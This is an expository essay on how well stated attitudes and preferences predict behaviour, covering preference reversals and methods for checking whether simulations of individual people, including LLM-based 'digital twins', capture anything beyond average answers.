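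A simulation that predicts attitudes is subject to these limits too. Suppose its answers correlate at .80 with the person's own answers, which correlate at .30 with some act. If the simulation has no other information bearing on the act, its answers will correlate with the act at about .80 × .30, or .24. A simulation built from a long interview may well have other information, since people mention what they do as well as what they think. Only a comparison with real acts can show whether the simulation uses that information correctly or makes behaviour match attitudes more closely than it does in people.

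### Some answers predict better than others

Correlations vary a good deal around the averages. Glasman and Albarracín noted that average correlations in the earlier literature ranged from −.20 to .73. Kraus had found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when people were certain of them, recalled them easily, held them steadily over time and had direct experience of what the attitude was about.

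Attitudes also seem to predict behaviour better when people have something at stake. In a study by Sivacek and Crano, students heard arguments about introducing comprehensive exams at their university. Attitudes correlated with behaviour at .64 among students who thought the exams would affect them a lot, and at .24 among those who thought they would hardly be affected. With about thirty students in each group, these numbers are rough, but the difference is large. Regan and Fazio's study, the only field study in Glasman and Albarracín's collection, found a correlation of .42 for people with direct experience of the issue and .04 for people without it. A simple comparison across all the studies in the collection did not show this advantage for direct experience, and Glasman and Albarracín concluded that experience helps mainly by making an attitude easier to recall.

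How well an attitude predicts behaviour also depends on the kind of evaluation. According to Conner and Norman, judgments of how pleasant or interesting an activity is correlate at .30 with doing it, while judgments of how healthy or harmful it is correlate at only .19. An interviewer predicting whether the father will come home earlier might do better to ask whether he enjoys evenings at home than whether he thinks they are good for the children.

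Asking people to explain their attitudes can make their answers less predictive of behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who builds simulations from interviews. In Wilson and Dunn's study, the correlation between attitude and behaviour was .25 for participants who analysed the reasons for their attitudes and .54 for those who did not. Sengupta and Fitzsimons found the same effect only after a delay. When participants acted at once, those who had analysed their reasons were slightly more consistent (.54 against .42), but five days later they were much less consistent (.27 against .49). In a third study, by Wilson and colleagues, giving reasons made no difference. One possible explanation is that people give the reasons that are easiest to put into words, adjust their attitude to fit them, and later act on something else.

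Expecting an audience may have a similar effect. Leippe and Elkin studied students for whom a proposed policy mattered personally. Attitudes correlated with behaviour at .74 among those who didn't expect to discuss their views with anyone, but at .08 among those who did. Each group had only 28 members, and all these experiments concern new products, puzzles and policies, so the same may not happen when a man talks about his family. But a two-hour interview combines an audience with repeated requests for reasons, so it is sensible to record what the person thinks before asking why.

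### From intention to action

Stated intentions predict behaviour better than stated attitudes do. Conner and Norman give an average correlation of .42 between intentions and later behaviour, over 465 studies, and McDermott (2016) cites an earlier estimate of .53. Attitudes correlate with intentions at .51. If attitudes influenced behaviour only through intentions, we'd expect them to correlate with behaviour at about .51 × .42, or .21. The observed correlation is higher, at .30, which suggests that part of the link between attitudes and behaviour doesn't depend on deliberate intentions. That seems plausible for a man who stays late at the office because he likes being there, without ever deciding to.

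None of these correlations shows whether changing somebody's intention changes their behaviour. People who already exercise tend to intend to exercise, for example, so the two would be correlated even if intentions had no effect. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change*, therefore collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned participants to either a treatment that strengthened their intentions or a control group. Relative to the control groups, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (*d*) and behaviour by 0.36.

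If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average treated participant had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group and did more of the target behaviour than about 64%. Behaviour changed a little over half as much as intention. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) concludes more generally that how well a factor predicts behaviour doesn't show how much changing that factor will change behaviour.

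Companies that test messages or products on simulated customers can predict intentions correctly and still overestimate behaviour. Suppose a gym advertisement raises a simulated audience's stated intention to join by two-thirds of a standard deviation, exactly as it would in the real audience. A manager who reads this result as a forecast of memberships will probably expect too many. Hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay or do and what they pay or do when the choice is real, can add to the overestimate.

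### Matching the question to the act

One problem with the early studies was that they asked about one thing and observed another. The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein described acts and attitudes by the same four elements. Each has a target (what it is directed at), an action (what the person does), a context and a time, although a survey item may leave some of these open. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), they reviewed the evidence and concluded that attitudes relate strongly to behaviour only when the two correspond closely in at least target and action.

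The best-known demonstration is a longitudinal survey reported in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation* (Davidson and Jaccard, 1979). Married women answered four questions of increasing precision, and the researchers then recorded whether the women used oral contraceptives over the next two years.

| Attitude towards | What the question adds | Correlation with use |
|---|---|---|
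| Birth control | | .08 |
| Oral contraceptives | The target | .32 |
| Using oral contraceptives | The action | .53 |
| Using oral contraceptives during the next two years | The time | .57 |

The women and their behaviour are the same in every row, and only the question differs. A forecaster would place 53% of the women in the correct half using the first question and 69% using the last. Naming the target and the action accounts for nearly all of the improvement, as expected from Ajzen and Fishbein's conclusion. The figure for birth control is low because a woman may strongly approve of it but use a method other than the one measured, or be trying for a baby.

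The rule also explains some of LaPiere's result, because the target and the context both differed between his letter and the visits. In the letter he asked about "members of the Chinese race", while the staff met a particular young, well-spoken couple, accompanied by an educated white man, in a lobby where a refusal would have been embarrassing.

A fair objection to the rule is that it works by making the question less and less about an attitude. Whether a woman favours using the pill herself over the next two years is nearly the same question as whether she plans to. A high correlation then shows that people can forecast their own behaviour moderately well, which is useful to know but is not what most people mean when they say that attitudes predict behaviour. The objection matters in practice to anyone building a simulation, because a simulation that does well on closely matched questions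 needs a new question for each act, and no survey covers every act that somebody may later want to predict.

A general attitude does better when the behaviour is general too. It predicts a single act poorly, but it can predict a person's conduct across many situations, because the accidents that affect each act partly cancel out. Suppose an attitude towards family life correlates at only .15 with each of twenty different acts, such as coming home for dinner on a given Tuesday, taking a child to the dentist or turning down a trip, and suppose that these acts correlate at .10 with one another. The attitude's correlation with the total of *k* acts is

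*k*·*r* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)·*ρ*),

where *r* is its correlation with each act and *ρ* is the correlation between acts. With these numbers it comes to .39. This is encouraging for the study of lived values, which show over time and not in any one act. It also means that a researcher who checks a simulation against one choice per person may wrongly conclude that what it has captured about them is worthless.

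Schwartz's ten values are even broader and specify no target, action, context or time. By the matching rule, a man's ranking of them should be almost useless for predicting where he will be next Thursday evening, but should better reflect how he has spent the last ten years. Correlating a value with a single act is therefore an unfair test. To test benevolence more fairly, a researcher could list a range of acts that express it, including some that require sacrifice, and compare how highly the man ranks benevolence with how many of the acts he does. The researcher should write the list before learning what he did, because almost any act looks like an expression of some value once we know he did it.

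### Saying is easier than doing

In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell gave a different reply, arguing that much of the gap between attitudes and behaviour is only apparent. In his view, saying something and doing it express the same disposition but differ in difficulty. Someone with a moderate amount of the disposition will do the easier one and not the harder one, without being inconsistent.

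In LaPiere's study the disposition was prejudice, and writing "no" on a form was an easy way to express it. Refusing a smiling couple in person was harder, because it meant a scene and a lost sale. An owner prejudiced enough to do the first but not the second would write "no" and still serve the couple, as most of them did. On this account, an owner would be truly inconsistent only if he wrote that he welcomed Chinese guests and then turned them away. LaPiere had one written yes and one refusal, so at most one owner among the places he visited could have done this. The account also fits the modern pattern, in which people's answers show less prejudice than their conduct, since it is now easy to say one isn't prejudiced and harder to act accordingly when choosing a tenant.

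Florian Kaiser and his colleagues revived the idea in 2010 and gave it a mathematical form, which they have applied mostly to protecting the environment. The formula is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*.

Here *p* is the probability that a person does a particular thing, *θ* (theta) is the strength of his attitude, and *δ* (delta) is the difficulty of doing it, including the money, effort and time it takes and other people's disapproval. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds. Solving for *p* gives 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)), so when attitude and difficulty are equal, the person is as likely to do the thing as not. Statisticians call this a Rasch model and also use it to score exams, with ability in place of attitude.

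Suppose one man has *θ* = 1 and another has *θ* = 2. Both get a survey item that is easy to agree with (*δ* = 0), such as a statement that fathers should spend time with their children. Both also get the chance to do something hard (*δ* = 3), such as giving up a well-paid shift every week to be with their children.

| | Agrees with the easy item | Does the hard thing |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude *θ* = 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
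| Attitude *θ* = 2 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Each man is far more likely to say it than to do it, and neither is a hypocrite. The second man is more than twice as likely as the first to give up the shift, but they will usually give the same answer. If their answers are independent, both will answer "agree" 64% of the time (0.73 × 0.88). In those cases, a simulation that returns "agree" for each man gets both answers right without having told the men apart.

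The formula also shows that a correct answer to an easy question helps a forecaster only a little. In a population where half the people are like the first man and half are like the second, a forecaster who has asked nothing would put a person's chance of doing the hard thing at 19%. That estimate rises to 20% if the person agrees with the easy item and falls to 17% if he disagrees, which few people do. The correlation between agreeing and acting is only about .04, even though the same attitude influences both. In a more varied population, with half the people at *θ* = 0 and half at *θ* = 3, the correlation rises to .26.

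So Campbell's argument defends people against the charge of inconsistency, but the survey answer still predicts the act just as badly. The argument does provide a remedy, which is to use items of graded difficulty. Kaiser's questionnaires combine opinions that almost everyone shares with regrets and claims about demanding behaviour, and they place a person by how far up the scale he goes. A builder could do the same by giving less weight to whether a simulation matches the father on "family is important" and more to whether it matches him on items that divide people who all agree with that.

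This approach can easily become circular, in the way Sen described for revealed preference. Kaiser addresses this by estimating the attitude from a questionnaire and testing it against a separate measure, such as whether people choose a vegetarian lunch or how much electricity they use in a year.

Psychologists also disagree about how difficulty affects the link between attitude and behaviour. Kaiser and Schultz (2009), in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, used survey data from five studies to compare three proposals. The link might get steadily stronger as behaviour becomes harder, because only committed people bother. It might get steadily weaker, because obstacles stop even the committed. Or it might strengthen and then weaken. The formula implies the third pattern. The two men differ by 15 percentage points on both the easy item and the hard act, but on a behaviour of intermediate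 difficulty (*δ* = 1.5) their probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62, a difference of 24 points. On an extremely hard behaviour (*δ* = 6), both probabilities are below 2% and the men's attitudes make almost no visible difference.

For simulating individuals, the weakest assumption is that a behaviour is equally difficult for everyone. That may be nearly true of switching off a light, but it is plainly false of leaving work at six, which is easy for a man with savings and a tolerant manager and much harder for one who is paying for his mother's care. When difficulty varies, a low probability of leaving at six may come from a weak attitude or high difficulty, and the formula can't be used to distinguish the two, because adding the same amount to both *θ* and *δ* leaves *p* unchanged. The builder would have to find out separately about each person's manager, savings and caring responsibilities.

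## Checking whether the way of asking changes the preference

A person can be asked to choose between two options or to put a price on each. If he has a settled preference, he should rank the same option higher either way. Economists call this assumption procedure invariance, and experiments since the 1970s have found that it often fails. A preference reversal occurs when changing only the method of asking changes which option a person ranks higher.

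### The original bets

In the classic experiments, reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets with nearly equal expected value, the average result per play over many plays. One bet in each pair offered a likely small win and the other an unlikely large one.

| | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $4 with probability .99 | $1 with probability .01 | .99 × 4 − .01 × 1 = $3.95 |
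| Long shot | $16 with probability .33 | $2 with probability .67 | .33 × 16 − .67 × 2 = $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students looked at twelve pairs like this and said which bet they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave detailed results for six pairs that had no bets in common, and found almost identical results in the other six. The students chose the safe bet in 51% of the pairs but asked a higher price for the long shot in 88%. Of the 173 students, 127 always asked more for the long shot in the pairs where they had chosen the safe bet.

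Carelessness can't explain this. Random slips should have produced reversals in both directions, but students who had chosen the long shot put a higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time. The students also weren't indifferent between the bets, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they went on to reverse them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price bets and choose between them in different ways. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount he could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, whereas someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. For the safe bet, the person setting a price starts at $4 and hardly needs to adjust. For the long shot, he starts at $16 and usually doesn't adjust enough. The students' asking prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the long shots and seven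 cents below it for the safe bets.

The kind of price requested also matters. In a second experiment, with a wider range of bets, students named the most they would pay to play a bet instead of the least they would sell it for. Their prices for the long shots averaged slightly below expected value. When students chose a safe bet, their prices reversed that preference 51% of the time, compared with 83% in the first experiment.

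The third experiment used real play, with 14 students who made every choice and named every price three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of an interview with one student who had chosen the safe bet all three times. He had priced it at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. Suppose someone sells him the long shot for 550 points, lets him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buys the safe bet back for 400. He has lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the same trades can be repeated, which economists call a money pump.

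The experimenters interviewed eleven of the students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings about the bets.

### A casino and some sceptical economists

Students playing for small sums may not try very hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic set up their game on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer, a roulette wheel and players who staked their own money. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), they analysed 53 complete games by 44 players. Seven of the players worked as dealers, and others included a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot. When these players chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 81% of the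 time.

The casino game also included bets on which players lost money on average. These help rule out the explanation that people ask high prices because they are bargaining or would rather play than sell. With these bets, both motives would have worked against the reversal, yet it appeared in 76% of the cases where it could. Players pricing these bets seem to have started from the amount they could lose, so they offered too much to get rid of the bet with the large loss, even when they had earlier chosen it over the other.

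The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that preference reversals threatened the theory of choice underlying economics. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports experiments they designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They first listed thirteen objections and possible artefacts, including the possibility that participants had behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They then paid participants, allowed them to say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and had economists run the sessions. The reversals persisted, and were if anything more frequent when participants had money at stake.

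Other economists tried stronger incentives. According to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, one team raised the payoffs, and Robert Reilly put the money on the desk in front of participants and increased the possible losses. Reversals became somewhat rarer in Reilly's study but didn't go away. Experimenters eventually eliminated them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, separated the effects of several of these conditions. Collins and James (2015) credit their study with making reversals less common, which Grether and Plott's original variations had not done.

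### Where the inconsistency comes from

A reversal shows that there is an inconsistency but not where it lies. People's preferences may be intransitive, meaning that they run in a circle. Someone might prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5 in cash, and $5 in cash to the safe bet. Or people's choices may be transitive but disagree with the prices they put on the bets. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished between these explanations by adding a fixed sum of cash to the comparison.

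A hypothetical participant chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter picks an amount between the two prices, say $5, and asks him to choose between the cash and each bet in turn.

| Cash or long shot? | Cash or safe bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | Intransitive preferences |
| Cash | Cash | He overpriced the long shot |
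| Long shot | Safe bet | He underpriced the safe bet |
| Cash | Safe bet | He did both |

In the second row, for example, he has said that the long shot is worth $6 to him and then given it up for $5. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) found the usual rate of reversals, between 40% and 50% of responses, but intransitive preferences accounted for only 10% of these. Overpricing the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds, and the rest involved underpricing the safe bet, either alone or together with overpricing the long shot. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is too high to fit the person's choices. As Slovic points out, this doesn't imply that the choice is the true preference and the price a distortion of it.

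A third explanation is that the reversals come from the procedure for obtaining prices. In the usual version, the participant states the lowest price at which he would sell a bet, and a random device then produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he sells at the offer. Otherwise he plays the bet. He has a reason to be honest, since by naming too high a price he risks missing an offer he would have liked. But some economists, including Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, pointed out that this reasoning relies on expected utility theory. The stated price determines which mixture of offers and bets the participant faces, so the task is a gamble too. Someone who evaluates gambles by another rule may do best to state a price that differs from what the bet is worth to him. He could then appear to reverse his preferences even though they were consistent.

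This explanation is ingenious, but it doesn't account for all the reversals. The 173 students in the first experiment made only imaginary bets, so no such device was used, and they still reversed their preferences. Tversky and colleagues also produced reversals without any gambling, by offering a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. Participants chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but when asked for the smallest immediate sum they would take in place of each payment, they put a higher figure on the later one 75% of the time.

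Tversky and colleagues favor an explanation called compatibility, in which people who must answer in dollars give more weight to whatever is already in dollars. If so, reversals should be less common when the prizes are not money. Slovic reports a study in which they fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or dinner for two.

Asking people to choose introduces its own bias, which Slovic calls the prominence effect. They tend to go by whichever feature matters most, partly because that makes the choice easy to justify. In one study, 67% of respondents chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. When other respondents instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied that preference.

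Reversals also occur with things people are proud to care about. Julie Irwin and her colleagues asked people to compare an improvement in air quality with a better computer. People tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% of respondents showed this reversal. Slovic's explanation is that people need reasons for a choice, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler. If family and money work the same way, a father may favour his children more when choosing between a free Friday and a bonus than when saying how large a bonus would make up for losing the Friday, though he could be sincere both times.

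### Made when asked, or found with practice?

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering. In his view, people facing an important, complex or unfamiliar decision have no stored preference to look up, so they work one out from whatever the question makes easy to use, such as a starting figure or a good reason.

Slovic's examples of such decisions include jobs, careers, homes and surgery, where we'd expect a person's values to show. His view still allows that people have values. The father's fear when his son is ill, for example, doesn't depend on a questionnaire. But how much salary he would give up for shorter hours may have no answer until somebody asks, and then the answer will depend partly on how they ask.

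Plott disagrees. His *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) proposes the discovered preference hypothesis. As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences, but early decisions in an unfamiliar task may not reveal them. With enough incentive and experience, the person arrives at "considered choices" that do. On this view, the students' prices were beginners' mistakes. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, explore what this would mean for surveys that ask people to value public goods. If the anomalies are errors in stated preferences, the standard theory can still hold, but the survey answers still contain the errors.

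The market experiments that eliminated reversals partly support Plott. However, Sugden and his colleagues tested the hypothesis around 2000 and found that violations of expected utility theory often persisted after repeated, paid experience. It is also unclear whether participants who lose money in a market by being inconsistent discover what they already wanted or just learn to make their answers agree so that nobody can exploit them.

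Kahneman objected to Plott's method. He thought Plott kept the rational model wherever it worked and brought in psychology only to explain its failures. Kahneman compared this to studying optical illusions while treating accurate vision as needing no explanation. People overestimate distances in fog, for example, which shows that they use blur to judge distance in clear weather too. Similarly, the starting figure that misleads people when they price a long shot probably also influences prices that look sensible.

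Even if Plott is right about decisions people make often, they get little practice at the biggest ones. The father may buy coffee every day but turn down a promotion only twice in his career. *Preference Discovery* models how people learn their own tastes and finds that they can rank things wrongly for their whole lives, especially things they rarely encounter or initially expect to dislike.

People whose answers conflict can sometimes say which one they stand by, as Kahneman argued in emails to Sugden in 2015. One of his examples was a pair of questions asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one, or after losing its price in cash. Those who first said they wouldn't replace the lost ticket often changed their minds after considering the lost cash, while those who answered the cash question first said they would buy a ticket in both cases. Kahneman inferred that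 people regarded the broader view of their money as closer to their "true self". He admitted that in other cases people are dumbfounded. Sugden doubts that people think about true selves as often, or as consistently, as Kahneman supposed.

Asking takes little effort, though, and a builder whose simulation will act for someone should do it. If the father chooses the free Friday over the bonus but values it at less money, the builder can show him both answers and record which he keeps, or that he can't decide.

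### When the decision is real

The casino players reversed their preferences even with their own money at stake, so the method of asking still matters when the stakes are real. Stakes do affect what people say they would pay. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three when the payment was hypothetical. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy and colleagues, 2005) used only studies that had obtained the hypothetical and real values in the same way, and found a median ratio of hypothetical to real value of 1.35 across 83 comparisons. The two results differ partly because a few studies with enormous ratios pull up an average but barely affect a median. The bias seems smaller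 still for ordinary consumer goods, at about 21% in *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020).

Dividing simulated customers' stated prices by 1.35 would be a poor correction for any one product, because the ratios vary widely. It would also leave the customers ranked in the same order. If some people exaggerate much more than others, a simulation that reproduces everyone's hypothetical answers exactly will still be wrong about who buys.

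Moral decisions can differ from hypothetical answers in the same way. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, first asked participants about dilemmas like this and then gave them a decision they believed was real. Participants saw two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. A machine was about to give the five mice a painful but non-lethal shock, and participants could press a button to shock the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, whatever the participants did.

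Of the participants facing the cages, 84% pressed the button. In a separate group who only read about the mice, 66% said they would press it. So people were about twice as likely to choose not to press it in the imagined case (34%) as in the real one (16%). Participants' answers to the earlier dilemmas did not predict who pressed the button, but were related to how people felt and thought about the decision.

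Two features of the study make the failure to predict less damning. Most of the dilemmas were about killing people, so by Ajzen and Fishbein's matching rule they were a poor match for a button that hurts a mouse. Each participant also made only one real decision, and nearly everybody decided the same way, which left little variation to predict. The comparison between the two mouse groups is fairer because both faced the same dilemma. There, people did more than the hypothetical answers suggested, whereas with money they usually pay less than they say they would. This difference makes it hard to apply a standard discount to hypothetical answers.

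### Varying the question in the test

A simulation built and tested with one way of asking reflects both the person and that way of asking. The 1971 experiment gives an idea of how much this can matter. Suppose a simulation reproduced all 173 students' choices, and its builder reasonably assumed that each student would also put the higher price on the bet he chose. That assumption would have been right for only 54% of the pairs, hardly better than a coin toss. Predicting that everyone asks more for the long shot would have been right for 88%, without using any information about individual students. In the casino, the corresponding figures were 57% and 86%.

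The bets were designed to produce reversals, so most pairs of options will produce fewer. But the simulation could have scored 100% on choices without the builder discovering the reversals. To find them, he can hold back a method of asking as well as some of the questions. If the simulation's material contains the father's choices between time and money, the test should include the prices he puts on the same options, and if possible both what he would pay for a free Friday and what he would accept to give one up. The father should answer the two versions some time apart, as the students did, so that he doesn't make his answers agree. The researcher should also carry out some of the choices for real.

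A simulation fails this test if it is more consistent than the man it represents, even if its answers look more sensible than his. It also fails if it reverses its preference where a typical person would but he doesn't. If he ranks the options the same way however the researcher asks, the builder has better evidence that the ranking reflects a concern of his rather than an effect of the questionnaire.

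### Are a model's judgments of one person consistent?

Some systems now ask a language model how much a user would pay for various things, fit a utility function that assigns each item a single dollar value to the replies, and then choose for the user. This approach makes sense only if one such function can reproduce the model's replies. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*.

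They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, short written descriptions of a user's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. They then asked two kinds of question. One was the most the user would pay for an item. The other presented two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them. If *U*(*x*) is the value of item *x* and *p* its price, the user gains *U*(*x*) − *p* by buying it. The answer to the second kind of question should therefore equal the difference between two such gains:

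[*U*(*y*) − *q*] − [*U*(*x*) − *p*],

where *y* is the second item and *q* its price.

Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most $400 for a flight that costs $220, and at most $500 for a better flight that costs $360. The gains are $180 and $140, so the better flight would have to be $40 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model's answer to the direct question is that the better flight could cost $30 more, the two methods differ by $70 and lead to different bookings.

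Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation between replies would not count as inconsistency. None of the six models gave answers that a single utility function could fully reproduce. The best-fitting function's typical error was modest for flights and apartments, at 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed prices. It was 19% to 45% for hotels, but the hotel questions had a different structure, so the comparison is rough. The two kinds of question produced reliably different answers in 42% to 88% of the comparisons, depending on the model. Each model reliably preferred opposite offers in one to six of its 48 comparisons. In those cases, an agent shopping for the user would have bought a different item depending on how its designer had phrased the question.

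These reversals are much rarer than those of the students and gamblers, but that doesn't mean the models are more consistent than people. Lichtenstein and Slovic chose their bets to provoke reversals, while Ford and colleagues used ordinary offers and counted a reversal only when both averages were clearly on opposite sides of zero. Ford and colleagues also assumed that a dollar is worth the same to the user however much he has already spent. A real traveller on a tight budget could violate that assumption without being confused about what he wants.

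Ford and colleagues acknowledge the larger limitation, that the study has no human data. They wrote the preference descriptions themselves, so there were no answers from a real traveller to show which of a model's two replies was closer to the truth. They propose putting both kinds of question to the people who supply the descriptions. That experiment would be more useful for person simulation, because a person may well be inconsistent about hotels, and a faithful simulation would have to be inconsistent about the same ones.

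## Finding out how much of a survey score is about the person

Suppose simulations of survey participants are 87% accurate. Someone who knew nothing about the participants, but knew how the public usually answers each question, could get much of that score. To see what a simulation has captured about each person, we have to remove the part of the score that comes from knowing the usual answers.

### Three people and three questions

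In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carl rate their agreement with three statements from 0 to 10. The item mean is the average human rating of a statement, and a person's deviation is how far their rating is from that mean. Part of the deviation is stable, meaning it would reappear if a researcher asked again next month. The rest is noise, caused by things like a passing mood or a misread word. Each cell below shows the sum of the item mean, the stable deviation and the noise, in that order.

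| | "Parents should make time for their children" | "I would take a pay cut to work shorter hours" | "I would move to another city for a promotion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 + 1 + 0 = 9 | 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 | 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Ben | 8 + 0 + 1 = 9 | 5 − 3 + 0 = 2 | 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 |
| Carl | 8 − 1 − 1 = 6 | 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 | 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 |

A real researcher sees only the totals. Suppose a simulation ignores who is answering and predicts 8, 5 and 3 for everybody. Its nine errors add up to 12 points, or 1.33 per answer on a ten-point range, so with partial credit for near misses it is 86.7% accurate. Its predictions also correlate strongly with each person's answers across the three statements (0.95 for Ana, 0.92 for Ben and 0.80 for Carl), because statements with high average ratings tend to get high ratings from each of them. But it predicts the same answer about a pay cut for Ana and Ben, who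 are five points apart, so it can't help an employer decide which of them to offer a four-day week.

Comparing the simulation with a retest doesn't expose the problem. Suppose the three people answer again a month later, with the same stable deviations and fresh noise. Ana now gives 10, 9 and 2, Ben gives 7, 1 and 4, and Carl gives 7, 5 and 3. The differences from their first answers also add up to 12 points, so the participants reproduce their own answers with 86.7% accuracy, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the constant prediction as reaching 100% of the retest benchmark. The retest and the constant prediction look different only when we subtract the item means. The deviations in the two rounds of human answers correlate at 0.74, while the constant prediction has no deviations to correlate.

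The retest isn't an upper limit on accuracy either. Somebody who knew the stable deviations exactly would miss each first answer only by its noise. These errors add up to 6 points, so the predictions would be 93.3% accurate. The retest is less accurate because both rounds contain noise.

We can divide the stable deviations once more, into a person signal and a question-specific part. The person signal is each person's average deviation, which is +1 for Ana, −1 for Ben and 0 for Carl. It may reflect only a habit of using the upper or lower end of a scale. The question-specific part is what remains after subtracting that average. Compared with how she answers in general, Ana is 2 points keener on trading pay for time and 2 points less keen on moving for a promotion. Any evidence a survey contains about somebody's priorities is mostly in this question-specific part.

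### What 88% of retest accuracy meant

The best public data for separating these parts is Twin-2K-500 (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Database Report*). A sample of 2,058 Americans completed four waves of questions over about a month in early 2025, spending nearly two and a half hours each in total. The first three waves covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. They also included classic experiments on judgment and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. The fourth wave repeated the experiments and the buying decisions, 88 questions in total. GPT-4.1-mini received each person's other answers as text and predicted their answers to these 88.

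Toubia and colleagues' digital twins were 71.72% accurate on average across 17 tasks. The participants' own retest accuracy was 81.72%, so the twins reached about 88% of it. Random guessing was 59.17% accurate, or 72% of the retest figure, so 88% is less close to complete than it sounds.

A year later, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reconstructed this evaluation and added the item-mean baseline, which predicts each person's answer with the average answer of the other participants. This baseline reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, while the twins, which simulate each person from hundreds of answers, reached 89.0%.

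The twins can score below the average because they sometimes get the average itself wrong. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of twins answered correctly, compared with roughly 10% of people. About 45% of participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried its own risk of death, compared with 4% of twins. About 45% of participants supported more deportations of people staying in the country illegally, compared with 26% of twins.

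The item-mean baseline is needed to interpret a simulation's score. If a prediction that uses no information about a person scores higher than the simulation, the simulation's score can't be good evidence that it has captured something about that person. The comparison is unfair if we treat the item mean as an alternative to simulation, because the mean requires human answers to the very question being predicted, and a simulation is supposed to work without them. Ahn and colleagues mention another team that left out such baselines for this reason.

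### Separating what lasts from what doesn't

Ahn and colleagues made the same comparison in three other data sets. The first comes from 19 newer studies that recruited from the Twin-2K-500 participants. The second, SocSci210, collects 210 social science experiments. Other researchers had fine-tuned the simulation model on 170 of them, and Ahn and colleagues tested it on the remaining 40. The third is the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES) survey, for which an earlier team had produced predictions with GPT-3.

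| Data set | Simulation's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| The 19 newer studies | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| SocSci210, held-out experiments | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |
| ANES, four attitude items | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |

Accuracy rules differ between data sets, so only figures in the same row are comparable. For the last column, Ahn and colleagues put the answers on a scale from 0 to 100, subtracted the mean human answer to each question from both the real and simulated answers, correlated the results across all people and questions, and squared the correlation. Predictions that are the same for everyone explain none of the remaining variation.

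The simulations do contain a little information about individuals. In the 19 studies, Ahn and colleagues reassigned each participant's predictions to another participant 10,000 times, and the share of variance they explained fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%.

People answer consistently enough that a simulation could do much better than the twins did. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, a median of about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues use these repeats to estimate that 61.2% of the variance in deviations is stable and 38.8% is noise. Of the stable part, 54.8 percentage points are specific to the question and only 6.4 are the person signal. No prediction can explain the noise, so the most any simulation could achieve on this measure is 61.2%, about twelve times the twins' 5.3%. A person's own earlier answers explain about 37% (the retest correlation, 0.612, squared).

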